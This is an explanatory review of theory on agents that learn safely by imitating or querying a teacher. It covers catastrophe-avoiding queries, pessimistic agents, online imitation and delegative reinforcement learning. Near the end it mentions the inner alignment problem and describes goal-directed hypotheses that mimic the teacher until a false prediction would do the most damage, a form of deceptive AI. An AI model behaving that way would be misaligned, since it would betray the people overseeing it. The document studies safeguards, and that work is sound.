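When the agent has only recordings of its teacher, the number of traces it needs can grow with the number of states. Viano and colleagues construct tasks where this happens even with only two steps and two candidate value functions. Knowing the exact reward function doesn't prevent this growth, even with queries, because the function shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

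In four simulated control tasks, the teacher was a network with 64 units per layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well when the agent's network was the same size and got worse as it shrank. OVI still performed well when the agent's network had two units per layer.

### Why a copy has no reason to expect a lead

OVI can learn a different policy from the teacher's, but that policy is only guaranteed to be about as good. Li and Zhang list this as a limitation of their own methods, while *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as part of the design, since imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

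The teacher's actions don't show what the alternatives are worth. Suppose the teacher always opens the left door in some room. The demonstrations would be the same whether the right door led to a larger prize or to nothing. An agent that tries the right door gains in the first case and loses in the second. Because it never sees rewards, it can't tell which case it is in, even afterwards. A guarantee has to hold in both cases, so it can't exceed the teacher's value.

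An agent needs further information to justify departing from what the teacher does. In the driving game, this was the designer's knowledge that speed and safety are both good. Having several teachers can also provide it. Sekhari and colleagues gave their pole-balancing agent up to five teachers, each competent on only part of the cart's track and acting at random elsewhere. By following whichever teacher seemed most certain, the agent outperformed the best teacher.

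Even a single teacher's errors may average out if they are random slips. A teacher who picks the correct door nine times in ten gets through the ten-room corridor in only 35% of attempts, but an agent that learns the teacher's most frequent choice in each room succeeds every time. If the teacher consistently mistakes the wrong door for the correct one in some room, the agent will learn that mistake too.

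## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that a new episode follows each failure. Walsh and colleagues' agent can fail 40 times because someone returns it to the start after each failure. If one failure can be final, the number of failures no longer measures the damage.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing. It can't leave either place, and it has no information about which action leads where.

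Going to Hell counts as one mistake, like falling down the lift shaft, but over T steps the agent earns T − 1 less reward than a teacher who goes to Heaven.

Without help, no agent can guarantee better than a coin toss. Suppose an agent takes the left action with probability p. If p is at least one half, consider the environment where the left action leads to Hell, and otherwise the one where the right action does. In that environment the agent goes to Hell with probability at least one half, so its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Learning doesn't help, because the agent finds out where an action leads only by taking it. Caution doesn't help either, because the agent must take one of two equally unfamiliar actions, whereas Stern and Juba's agent could leave a task alone when it had no certain plan.

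A single query solves the problem, while a trace after the failed attempt would come too late.

Researchers have usually assumed that mistakes can be undone. Some reset the agent at regular intervals, and others require that the agent can get from any state to any other. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on robot learning, drops the second assumption but keeps a human who can repair the damage. A robot arm may push an object out of its own reach, a mistake it can't undo itself, but it can then call a person to put everything back. Another approach is to give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy that is certain to be safe, so that it can avoid irreversible mistakes. Plaut and his co-authors wanted a guarantee for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, gets no resets and has only a teacher to ask.

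### The chance of getting through the whole run

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied an agent whose only goal is to avoid a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each step the agent observes an input, such as an X-ray. It either chooses an action itself or queries the teacher and takes the teacher's action. The payoff μ for a step is the probability that the step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps is therefore the product of the payoffs.

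The agent never sees these payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody sees the same outcome as a driver who waited, despite having taken a large risk. The agent can therefore learn only from the teacher's answers.

Its regret compares the two products on a logarithmic scale:

R = log(μ₁ᵀ × … × μ_Tᵀ) − log(μ₁ᴬ × … × μ_Tᴬ),

where the superscripts T and A stand for the teacher's and the agent's actions on the same inputs. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of getting through is about 99% of the teacher's. The logarithm matters on long runs, when even the teacher is likely to fail. If the teacher gets through with probability one in a million and the agent with probability one in a billion, the difference between the two probabilities is tiny, but the regret is about 6.9.

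Online learning is the study of agents that are judged on how they perform while they learn. In most of the field, an algorithm is considered good if its average regret per step goes to zero. That standard is too weak when a mistake cannot be undone. The table shows three agents on a run of 10,000 steps, with a teacher who never causes a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe at each step | Sum over 10,000 steps | Chance of getting through |
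|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (1/√T) | 100 | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 (1/T) | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If the first agent keeps its risk per step at 1/√T on longer runs, its average regret goes to zero, yet it is practically certain to cause a catastrophe. The second agent's risk per step falls much faster, but it still fails in most runs. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows.

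The requirement compares runs of different planned lengths, so it is consistent with the fact that additional steps within a run can only add risk when the teacher is perfectly safe. An agent that plans for a million steps has to be more careful from the first step than one that plans for 10,000, enough that its total risk is smaller despite the longer run.

### Learning from similar cases

An agent that can't test an action needs some other reason to believe that it is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that an action the teacher chose in one case is nearly as good in a similar case. They call this local generalization. If π(x) is the teacher's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

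|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Both payoffs on the left are for the current input x. The first is for the action that the teacher would take now, and the second is for the action that the teacher took in the other case.

In the paper's example, a doctor decided to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the agent then sees a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the new spot is at most 0.001 more dangerous than doing what the doctor would do.

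The assumption would fail if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm and the agent measured similarity only in millimetres. Plaut and his co-authors reply that the two spots are then not similar, and that a better description would place them far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far the current case is from earlier ones, not this description or the value of L. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut and his co-authors prove that without local generalization, no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe with few queries, even if the teacher's policy is simple.

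### Why similarity alone is not enough

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that local generalization doesn't rescue the agent by itself. It covers every algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T, so that the share of steps with a query goes to zero. In the worst case, the regret of any such algorithm grows without limit, at a rate of at least

L × √(T/(Q + 1)),

ignoring constants, where Q is the expected number of queries. Even if the teacher never causes a catastrophe, the agent causes one with a probability that goes to 1.

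The proof constructs an environment in which the teacher's answers give the agent very little information. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into equal sections, and there are two actions. A coin toss for each section determines which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section, but the danger falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at each edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

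Plaut and his co-authors use √(Q × T) sections, a number between the number of queries, Q, and the number of steps, T. With only Q sections, the agent could ask once in each and know everything. With T sections, it could ask in hardly any of them, but the sections would be so narrow that local generalization would limit the danger in each and keep the regret constant, at about L/8.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps and makes 100 queries. There are then 10,000 sections, and at least 9,900 of them never contain a query. The agent has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time, or on about 495,000 steps. Because the sections are so narrow, each wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over 495,000 wrong actions, these probabilities add up to about 12.4, and the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about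 four in a million.

No single guess in this example is reckless. The agent fails because there are too many independent things to learn.

### Policies simple enough to learn

The construction works because the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result requires the policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. There are two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn, both usually defined for two actions.

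In mistake-bound learning, the Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For the bar owner with 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, it is at most eight.

A finite Littlestone dimension is a strong requirement. The robot arm with an unknown weight limit doesn't meet it if the limit can be any real number, because the adversary can then force mistakes forever.

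The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For the weight limit it is 1, because a single box may be liftable or not, but no limit lets the arm lift the heavier of two boxes and drop the lighter one. In the construction for Theorem 4.1, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, since inputs taken one from each section can have any combination of safe actions, so it grows without bound as T grows.

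A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smoothed, meaning that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for the next input and can't concentrate it too much. The probability of any set of inputs can be at most 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs follow the baseline exactly, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full control.

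Smoothing makes the weight limit learnable because the adversary can no longer choose a box's exact weight. Suppose the limit is between 0 and 1 kg, and the agent always guesses the middle of the range where the limit could still be. Each mistake at least halves this range, so after ten mistakes it is less than a gram wide. With σ = 0.1, the probability that the next box's weight falls in the range is then at most about 1%, and this bound halves with each further mistake.

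Plaut and colleagues prove that if either condition holds along with local generalization, the agent's total regret and its rate of queries both go to zero. In general, it is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an adversary with full control.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The algorithm has two parts. The first is a default learner, an ordinary learning algorithm that would do well if no mistake were final. The other part decides when to overrule it. In the version from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, every step goes as follows:

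1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent searches its stored cases for one that is within a distance ε of the current state and in which the teacher took the proposed action.
3. If it finds such a case, it takes the proposed action.
4. If it finds none, it queries the teacher, takes the teacher's action and stores the case.
5. On a random share k/T of all steps, the default learner also receives the teacher's answer, so the agent queries on those steps even if the state is familiar.

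A state counts as familiar only for a particular action. Suppose the default learner proposes to ignore a 3.1 mm spot, and ε is 0.2 mm. If the doctor ignored a 3 mm spot earlier, the agent ignores this one too. If the only stored case nearby is a 3.05 mm spot for which the doctor ordered a biopsy, the agent asks the doctor.

One possible default learner gives each candidate policy a weight. It chooses each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. Whenever it receives an answer, it multiplies by about 0.37 the weight of every policy that would have answered differently, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

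The default learner limits how often the agent disagrees with the teacher, and the check in step 2 limits how much a disagreement can cost. When the agent goes ahead, the teacher has taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so by local generalization the action is at most Lε more dangerous than the teacher's choice. The total risk that the agent adds is therefore at most

Lε × (number of disagreements).

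The mistake bounds in the earlier sections limited only the second factor.

The check would be of little use if the agent had to ask all the time, but the number of queries about unfamiliar states is limited. Some come when the default learner's proposal was wrong, and there are no more of these than the default learner makes mistakes. The others come when the proposal was right. For any one action, the states in this second group are all more than ε apart, because a state within ε of an earlier one would have been familiar. If the states lie in a region whose longest distance is D, and each state has n dimensions, there can be at most about (D/ε)ⁿ of them for each action.

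### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

An agent may avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to MDPs in which the agent must also collect rewards. These MDPs are multichain, meaning some states may be impossible to reach from others, and they may have infinitely many states. The agent is never reset. Regret is again the teacher's total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path.

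The proof consists of three reductions. Each shows that an agent that can solve an easier problem can also solve a harder one.

The first turns a learner that sees the right answer after every prediction into one that sees answers only when it asks. The new learner asks on a random share k/T of the steps and ignores the rest, so each mistake in this sample represents about T/k mistakes overall. The bar owner, who makes at most eight mistakes with feedback every evening, would make at most 160 on average with feedback on one evening in 20.

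This multiplication is acceptable only if the original learner makes very few mistakes. Typical bounds in online learning grow with √T, which is too fast for the final result. When the teacher's policy is in the class, one candidate predicts every answer correctly, and the bound is much lower, of order d × log T + 1/σ, where d is the VC dimension.

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states, which turns a learner with few disagreements into an agent that avoids catastrophe.

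The third is the surprising one, because it doesn't change the algorithm. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in every environment that meets the assumptions also earns nearly as much reward as the teacher. Such an algorithm must avoid catastrophe no matter what counts as one, so it has to stay close to the teacher's behaviour in general. Avoiding catastrophe in just one environment isn't enough to guarantee a high reward there.

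To prove this, Plaut and his co-authors split the regret in two by asking what the teacher would earn at each step in the agent's current state:

- State-based regret is what the teacher earns in their own states minus what the teacher's actions would earn in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's situation is.
- Action-based regret is what the teacher's actions would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there. It measures how much worse the agent acts in the situation it is in.

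An agent that enters the Hell state has a state-based regret of T − 1 and an action-based regret of zero. An agent that passes up a reward without changing its next state has only action-based regret.

Action-based regret is easy to limit. The agent loses at most one step's reward each time it disagrees with the teacher, so its total regret is at most the number of disagreements.

For state-based regret, the proof tracks how much the agent's probability of being in different states differs from the teacher's. It measures this with Δ, the largest amount by which the teacher's probability of being in any set of states exceeds the agent's. Δ starts at zero because both have the same starting distribution over states. At each step, Δ can grow by at most the difference between the next-state distributions that the teacher's action and the agent's action would produce from the agent's current state.

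The earlier guarantee limits the sum of these differences. If "avoiding catastrophe" at each step is defined as landing in a set of states picked for that step, the agent's regret is exactly this sum. Nobody has to choose the sets in advance, because the agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for all permitted definitions of catastrophe at once. If R is the bound on regret in the catastrophe problem, then Δ is at most R at every step, and the state-based regret over the whole run is at most T × R.

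Since R shrinks as T grows, T × R grows more slowly than T. Theorem 10 states the result. Suppose the teacher's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension d, or with finite VC dimension d and smoothed transitions, and suppose local generalization holds for the transitions. Then, up to constants,

regret ≤ L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

queries ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

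where D is now the longest distance between any two states the agent visits, and the 1/σ terms disappear in the Littlestone case. The average regret per step and the rate of queries both go to zero. Plaut and his co-authors believe that this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

### One million steps

The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) is only slightly below 1 for every n. The table gives T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for a run of a million steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and other factors. The threshold for familiarity, ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), is a fraction of the whole region's size.

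| Dimensions n | Exponent | Queries in a million steps | Threshold ε | Steps needed before the query rate falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 | 0.001 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | about 316,000 | 0.1 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | 0.28 | 10⁴⁴ |

With one dimension, the teacher answers on about 3% of the steps, which takes almost 90 hours at ten seconds per answer. The default learner disagrees with the teacher on about 32 steps. Each disagreement adds a risk of at most 0.001 × L, so the total added risk is at most about 0.03 if L is 1. The bound on lost reward is again about 32,000, out of a possible million.

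With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on more than half of the steps. The bound on lost reward is also more than half of the total reward it could earn, so the theorem guarantees very little. This is because the number of distinct cases grows so quickly with dimension. A line of length 1 has room for about 1,000 points spaced 0.001 apart, but the same spacing in ten dimensions would allow about 10³⁰. The algorithm therefore has to treat some states as similar even though they are more than a quarter of the region's width apart. Ten numbers would also be very few for describing a patient or a traffic scene.

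The agent doesn't need to know the constant L, but the bound on regret is proportional to it, so a large L can weaken the guarantee as much as a high dimension can. With one dimension and L = 100, the 32 disagreements could add up to a risk of about 3 in a run of a million steps, so the agent might well fail.

The 2025 catastrophe paper gives up some independence for more safety. With one dimension and a million steps, its bound allows 100,000 queries instead of 32,000, while the part of the added risk that depends on the number of steps falls from about 0.03 to 0.01.

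Irreversible mistakes alone don't explain the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinitely many states when every error is recoverable. Learning about a large space one neighbourhood at a time is slow whether or not errors can be undone. In these bounds, the teacher's answers make up for the agent's inability to recover from mistakes.

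### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

Plaut and his co-authors say plainly that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and the dimension is only one of their reasons.

The agent must measure the distance between states perfectly. In practice it would need a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and building a reliable one is an open problem. It is also unclear whether existing detectors measure the kind of distance for which local generalization holds. Suppose two patients' X-rays look alike, but one patient has an immune disorder that the agent's description leaves out. The agent finds a close match, so it has no reason to ask for help and takes the action that was right for the other patient.

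The designer must also know a class of policies that contains the teacher's. The default learner replaces this class with a finite list of policies that approximates it. In the smoothed case, the list has at most (41T)ᵈ policies. For a million steps, that is up to 41 million policies if d is 1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ if d is 2. The learner has to update the weight of every policy on the list. Faster methods exist for ordinary online learning, and Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that they can be adapted.

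The environment may be unbounded, but the bound on queries is of little use if the agent roams too widely. The number of queries grows with Dⁿ, and an agent that wanders at random along a line tends to cover a distance of about √T. With ε = 1/√T, the number of unfamiliar places could then be of order T, so the bound would allow a query at every step. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. In the smoothed case, if the baseline is spread evenly over a continuous space, the theorem doesn't cover actions that lead to one exact state.

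The teacher must always be available, answer before the agent acts and give the same answer in the same state. They needn't be optimal, but the agent will be only as safe as they are. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that the teacher in a high-stakes application should be safe almost all the time, and that if no such teacher exists, perhaps nobody should use the application. The agent also doesn't use the rewards it earns, so like the imitators that never see rewards, it has no basis for doing better than its teacher.

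Some of these limits arise because the agent starts with no data. If it had a set of recordings before its first step, it wouldn't need to cover the whole space with queries, much as Li and Zhang's driver learned where the cliff edge was from recordings before asking anything. The agent could also learn from near misses, as people become more careful about food after serious but not fatal food poisoning. The model leaves out this kind of experience, since the agent learns only from answers.

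### When the number of states is finite

With a finite number of states, an agent can eventually ask about every one, so it needs no measure of similarity. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with a different form of help. The agent specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a sample run of that policy. It learns what its own policy would lead to, whereas a query tells it what the teacher would do. Somebody must be able to produce the run without causing the harm the agent is trying to avoid, for example in a simulator.

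For a large class of multichain MDPs, Maillard and colleagues prove a bound of order √T on a measure they call active regret, using about log T steps of rollouts. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, compared with 32,000 for both regret and queries in the one-dimensional case above. In small grid worlds, their algorithm outperformed R-max and another optimistic algorithm that explores without help.

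The comparison is less favourable than it appears from these numbers, because the constants in the bound include γ*, which Plaut and colleagues describe as roughly capturing how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, γ* makes both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T, which is no better than requesting help at every step. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states. Theorem 10 contains no quantity like γ*, so it holds even when a wrong action is as bad as possible, as long as similar states require similar actions.

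## How can an agent with many hypotheses decide when to defer to its teacher?

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when no stored case resembles the current state. An agent that keeps a list of hypotheses about its world or its teacher can instead ask when the hypotheses that are still plausible disagree. This method needs no measure of distance between states, and it allows the right action to depend on everything that has happened so far. But the agent has to keep track of a great many hypotheses, and the true one must be on the list.

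### Thick, patchy or thin ice

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a frozen pond every morning and can either walk around it or take the quicker way across. Its designer supplies three hypotheses: the ice is thick, patchy or thin. The robot's prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it has any evidence, is 0.5 for thick, 0.3 for patchy and 0.2 for thin. The hypotheses also predict that the ice will be quiet instead of creaking on 90% of mornings if it is thick, 50% if it is patchy and 10% if it is thin.

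After each morning, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are called the posterior. After one quiet morning the products are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02, which add up to 0.62, so the posterior for thick ice is 0.45/0.62, or 0.726.

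| Quiet mornings so far | Thick | Patchy | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.156 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.093 | 0.0005 |

The halving algorithm rules out a hypothesis after one contradiction. Here, the hypothesis that the ice is thin becomes less and less likely but never impossible, so the designer has to decide when a probability is small enough to ignore.

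### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that sees its rewards and acts in one endless run without resets. Its set of possible worlds can be countably infinite, so it could include every world that a computer program can simulate.

The designer picks a level of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent selects worlds in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, and ignores the rest. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across the selected worlds.

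Suppose walking around the pond has value 0.6 whatever the ice is like. Crossing has value 0.9 on thick ice, 0.7 on patchy ice and 0 on thin ice, where the robot falls through and gets no further reward. With β = 0.9, the robot at first has to consider all three worlds, so it walks. After one quiet morning, thick and patchy ice together have probability 0.968. The robot now ignores thin ice and crosses, although its posterior probability of thin ice is still 3%. With β = 0.99 it waits for a second quiet morning, and with β = 0.999 for a third.

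A pessimist on its own would rarely try anything new, so the agent needs a teacher to show it what else is possible. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world and one model of the teacher at random, each according to its posterior. It calculates the value X that this teacher would earn in this world, and compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own plan. It defers if

X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number that it draws afresh at each step. It also defers if Y is zero, which means that every plan could end in disaster. If the robot draws thick ice and a teacher who crosses, then X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6. With Z spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers with probability 0.15. If it thinks the teacher is as likely to walk as to cross, its overall chance of deferring on the first morning is 4.5%.

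Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the teacher's, to within any margin, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the teacher remained better by some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. Because the true world and the true model of the teacher always keep some posterior probability, and Z can be arbitrarily small, the agent would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. All the worlds it considers would eventually give the same predictions about the results of the teacher's next k actions. If those actions were better, the planner would have chosen them, so the teacher's advantage must lie more than k steps ahead. This holds for every k, and discounting makes sufficiently distant rewards worth almost nothing, so the teacher can't remain better by a fixed amount.

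This comparison starts both policies from the agent's current position, so earlier errors don't count against the agent, even if they left it at the bottom of the lift shaft. A separate theorem provides the protection against falling through the ice.

### Respect for precedent

The agent considers enough hypotheses that, for any event that has never happened, such as the robot going through the ice, one of them matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish this hypothesis from the true one before the event, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, stays constant until then. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this hypothesis when it computes the worst case. Any action that would cause the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

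With w for the prior of the true world, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even to have thought of it. But if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Events that need a long description would usually have a smaller c, so a given β protects best against simple kinds of disaster. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which may make w much larger.

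The theorem makes an exception for the teacher, who may cause the event while acting for the agent. After that, the event has a precedent and the agent may cause it too.

Even a very pessimistic agent can outperform its teacher. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the teacher chooses by tossing a fair coin. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Their argument that it would also surpass people at complicated tasks is only informal. An agent with β = 0.99 can exploit any pattern that is 99% certain to be real, and they believe people very often overlook such patterns.

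Neither performance result gives a bound on how long the agent takes to match its teacher, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite bound on performance for environments this general. Mentee, a related agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), also learns to earn at least as much as its teacher, again with no known bound on how long this takes. It plans for the average of its possible worlds instead of the worst and explores only by deferring.

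### An imitator that underestimates its teacher

An agent that only has to imitate doesn't need a model of the world, and there are finite bounds for this easier problem. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) again studies one endless run. The teacher's actions may be random and may depend on the whole history. The agent's hypotheses are now about the teacher.

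The numbers from the pond can be reused. Suppose a teacher opens the left door 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every "left" changes the probabilities just as a quiet morning did. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It goes down the hypotheses from the most probable, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total for itself and all those above it.
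2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives.
3. It chooses an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it queries the teacher.

With α = 0.1, this gives:

| Answers so far | Hypotheses kept | Opens left unaided | Opens right unaided | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
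| left | 90% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| left, left | 90% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| left, left, left | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row shows how the agent can go wrong. A teacher who tosses a coin gives three lefts in a row one time in eight. The agent then stops asking, and because it learns only from answers, it never discovers its error. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior. For the coin-tosser, this bound is only two thirds. Setting α = 0.003 raises it to 99%, but the agent then needs ten lefts in a row to rule out a coin-tosser.

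As long as the true hypothesis stays on the shortlist, the agent is never more likely to take a given action unaided than the teacher would be. The agent therefore never takes an action that the teacher would never take.

### Why the queries never have to stop

Let θ be the probability of a query at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the entire endless run is at most

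|A| × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. A finite sum of cubes doesn't imply a finite number of queries. If θ at step t is 1/√t, the cubes add up to about 2.6 over the whole run. The agent still makes about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million, so the total grows forever while the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. A constant rate of 1% would break the bound, because every step would add another millionth. In general, the expected number of queries in T steps can grow no faster than T^(2/3).

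One reason the queries may never end is that the teacher may act at random. No finite number of answers can distinguish a teacher who goes left 90% of the time from one who goes left 89.999% of the time, so some hypotheses may still disagree.

The cube comes from how the agent collects data. In ordinary prediction, where the learner sees every outcome, Cohen and colleagues show that the squared disagreement among the leading hypotheses has a finite expected sum. Hypotheses that predict badly lose probability and drop off the shortlist. But the imitator sees the teacher's action only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and this adds a third factor of θ to the square.

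The constants are very large. For the two doors with α = 0.003 and w = 0.3, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 6.8 billion, so the agent could query at every step for that many steps without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

In a simulation, the agent needed far fewer queries. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, in place of an employee who works by intuition. Each client wants four features, such as a Michelin star, to appear with particular frequencies, and quits once the recommendations clearly don't fit. The agent started with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it queried the employee about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the agent's hypotheses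 included the employee's true frequencies, and each client's preferences could be learned separately.

Imitation matters mainly for its consequences, and the bound on these also depends on θ. When the agent may either act or ask, the overall probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times its probability with the teacher in charge. If θ is 0.01 throughout a ten-step task, any event is at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be under the teacher, provided that the true hypothesis stays on the shortlist and the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action. The guarantee weakens on long runs because the 1 + θ factors from each step multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event's probability under the agent still goes to zero as its probability under the teacher does, but the bound shrinks only as a power of a logarithm.

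### Doing better than a safe teacher

An imitator has no reason to surpass its teacher. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares the agent with the best possible policy, in a world where some mistakes can't be undone. It assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each of the N hypotheses describes both the world and the teacher.

The teacher must be "sane", Kosoy's term for someone who, in every state, never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. A sane teacher may still waste most of their time.

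At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the teacher some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it defers. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that very unlikely hypotheses don't make it defer.

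Suppose the ice is thick, and the teacher walks around the pond nine mornings out of ten and crosses on the tenth. Some of the robot's hypotheses describe teachers who never cross, so at first it defers whenever it would otherwise cross. One crossing by the teacher eliminates all of these hypotheses and shows the robot that crossing is safe. The robot works out for itself that crossing is better than walking around, so it can then cross every morning and earn 0.9, while the teacher averages 0.63.

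The first condition must hold without exception, because if a teacher once takes a risk and no harm follows, the agent may conclude that it can take the same risk every time.

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1. With discount factor γ, the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of deferrals is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The number of steps that matter is about 1/(1 − γ). If that number rises from ten thousand to 100 million, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten, while the bound on deferrals rises only tenfold. The designer must fix γ in advance, because the length of the intervals and the threshold η depend on it.

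The proof limits the number of deferrals by limiting how much information the agent can gain. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N. When it defers over a proposed action, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η imply that the teacher takes that action more than a fraction ε of the time, and others with a total probability of at least η imply that the teacher never does. Seeing the teacher's choice therefore gives the agent information of order ηε on average. The agent can't gain more than ln N in total, so it defers at most about ln N/(ηε) times. It also gains information from rewards, unless they would be the same under every hypothesis, in which case the policy it is following is already optimal under all of them.

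The worst-case bound on regret also grows with N^(3/2). With two actions, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring an unspecified constant, this bound falls below 1 only when the horizon is nearly 10²⁰ steps. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

### How likely was the truth to begin with?

All three theorems require the truth to be on the list with a positive prior. To meet this requirement for worlds, Cohen and Hutter list every computable one. For teachers, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the 2022 paper, adds that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, so it doesn't have to contain a model of itself. The paper acknowledges that a computer model of a real teacher will always be somewhat wrong. It suggests a good approximation on the list would probably be enough, but doesn't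 prove this.

A prior can be positive but too small to be useful. One commenter on the post imagined N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions, where at each decision some hypothesis that has been right so far disagrees with the others. The agent can't tell which side is right, so it has to ask the teacher all N times. In such cases the number of queries grows as 1/w, where w is the prior on the correct hypothesis, and the commenter thought that w for an accurate model of a person might be below 2^(−10¹⁴). The example is less artificial if some hypotheses are goal-directed programs that predict the teacher correctly until a false prediction would do the most damage.

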